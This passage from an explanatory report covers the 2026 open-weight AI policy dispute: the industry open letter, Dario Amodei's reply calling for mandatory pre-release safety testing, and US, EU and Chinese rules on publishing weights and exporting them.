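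### The July 2026 letter

These arguments became a public dispute after Kimi K3 came out in July. The model performed nearly as well as the best American systems at a fraction of the price, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models. On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against restrictions.

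It began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that the three biggest companies missing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sold the leading closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Intel, IBM, Palantir, SpaceX, Hugging Face, the security company CrowdStrike and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

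Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small companies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They also say that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition spreads the gains more widely. They ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

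They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. Besides the arguments discussed earlier about the needs of defenders and the value of outside scrutiny, they argue that closed models can also be breached or misused. They defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted legal and commercial rules for unlawful distillation.

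The point about defenders is a reasonable argument against a ban, at least for cybersecurity, but not against testing a model before its weights are published.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the US has and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to that danger, since the most dangerous model might go secretly to China's army and security ministry. His second fear is misuse and misalignment. He says open weights may increase that risk, but that testing should be used to determine whether they do. He thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight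 models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He proposed three measures instead:

- The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

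Amodei also rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a capable enough model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. This agrees with the earlier comparison of the offence-defence balance in the two fields, although no published trial has shown a model giving anyone that much help.

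Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signatories that don't sell chips or computing services still want cheaper models to build products with. Critics including David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. His first two measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

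Mishcon de Reya adds that a rich laboratory can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small open-source team can. It also finds the complaint about distillation hard to accept from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. Anthropic's June 2026 framework partly addresses the concern about cost, because it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

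Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Google and OpenAI, since both sell closed models. The International Center for Law & Economics reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI had argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development, a claim the center disputes. If Ball is right, people worried about loss of control might welcome the slowdown.

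Neither side wants a general ban, so they are closer than the dispute suggested. It remains unclear what should happen when an open-weight model fails a safety test. Anthropic's framework suggests that in extreme cases an agency could restrict access to models already in use, but no agency can do that once people have downloaded the weights, so it would have to stop publication beforehand. If every model near the frontier failed, this would amount to a ban on open frontier models.

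Amodei also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would have to take part. He thinks it might, since AI-enabled biological weapons threaten China too. An agreement on testing would be difficult for many of the same reasons as a coordinated pause, but each country would give up less, because development could continue.

### Current policy in the US, the EU and China

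The US does not restrict the publication of weights, and Gladstone's proposal to criminalise it has not been adopted. An executive order from June 2026 allows the government to examine some models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed companies a framework for these tests. According to American reports relayed by Xinhua (2026), the framework applied only to closed American models with leading cyber abilities, submission was voluntary, and American open-weight models were exempt at first. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know exactly which models it covered.

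The exemption for open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model if a problem appears after release, so testing beforehand matters more for an open one. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that open models should meet the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones.

American officials have also considered discouraging the use of Chinese models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reported on 18 November that the administration might make companies that use Chinese models disclose this on their websites. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The administration had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. An article in Just Security argues that stopping American open releases would probably not slow China, and would send the many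 users who can't afford closed systems to Chinese models.

The EU allows developers to publish weights but places extra duties on those with the most capable models. Its AI Act (2024) exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Incident reports are less useful for open models because developers can't see how most people use them.

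China's policy may matter most, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, which some people took as approval of open weights without limits. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that he also called for security and controllability in the same speech. Officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

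On 16 October China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* describes three criteria, any one of which could bring a large model under the rules: training with at least 10^26 calculations, a size of at least 2 trillion parameters, or a world top-ten place on certain rankings. Foreigners could still use covered models through websites and apps, but transferring the weights abroad would generally require a licence. The draft would also prohibit exports of some AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure.

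However, the draft has a large exception for open models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, it doesn't cover technology already in the public domain, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. As written, the rules would probably let companies keep publishing weights while giving the government a record of each release and an easy way to tighten the policy later. Thorbecke reads the draft similarly in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*.

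Public comment on the rules closed on 15 November, and they were still a proposal in early December. A temporary duty to register some exports is already in force. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, says this duty covers licensing model weights for use abroad, and warns companies not to act as if the promised open-source exceptions were already in effect.

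Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. The draft rules may have influenced them, but so may commercial motives and the misuse of earlier models. In October CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and the rules cannot recall the copies those hackers have.
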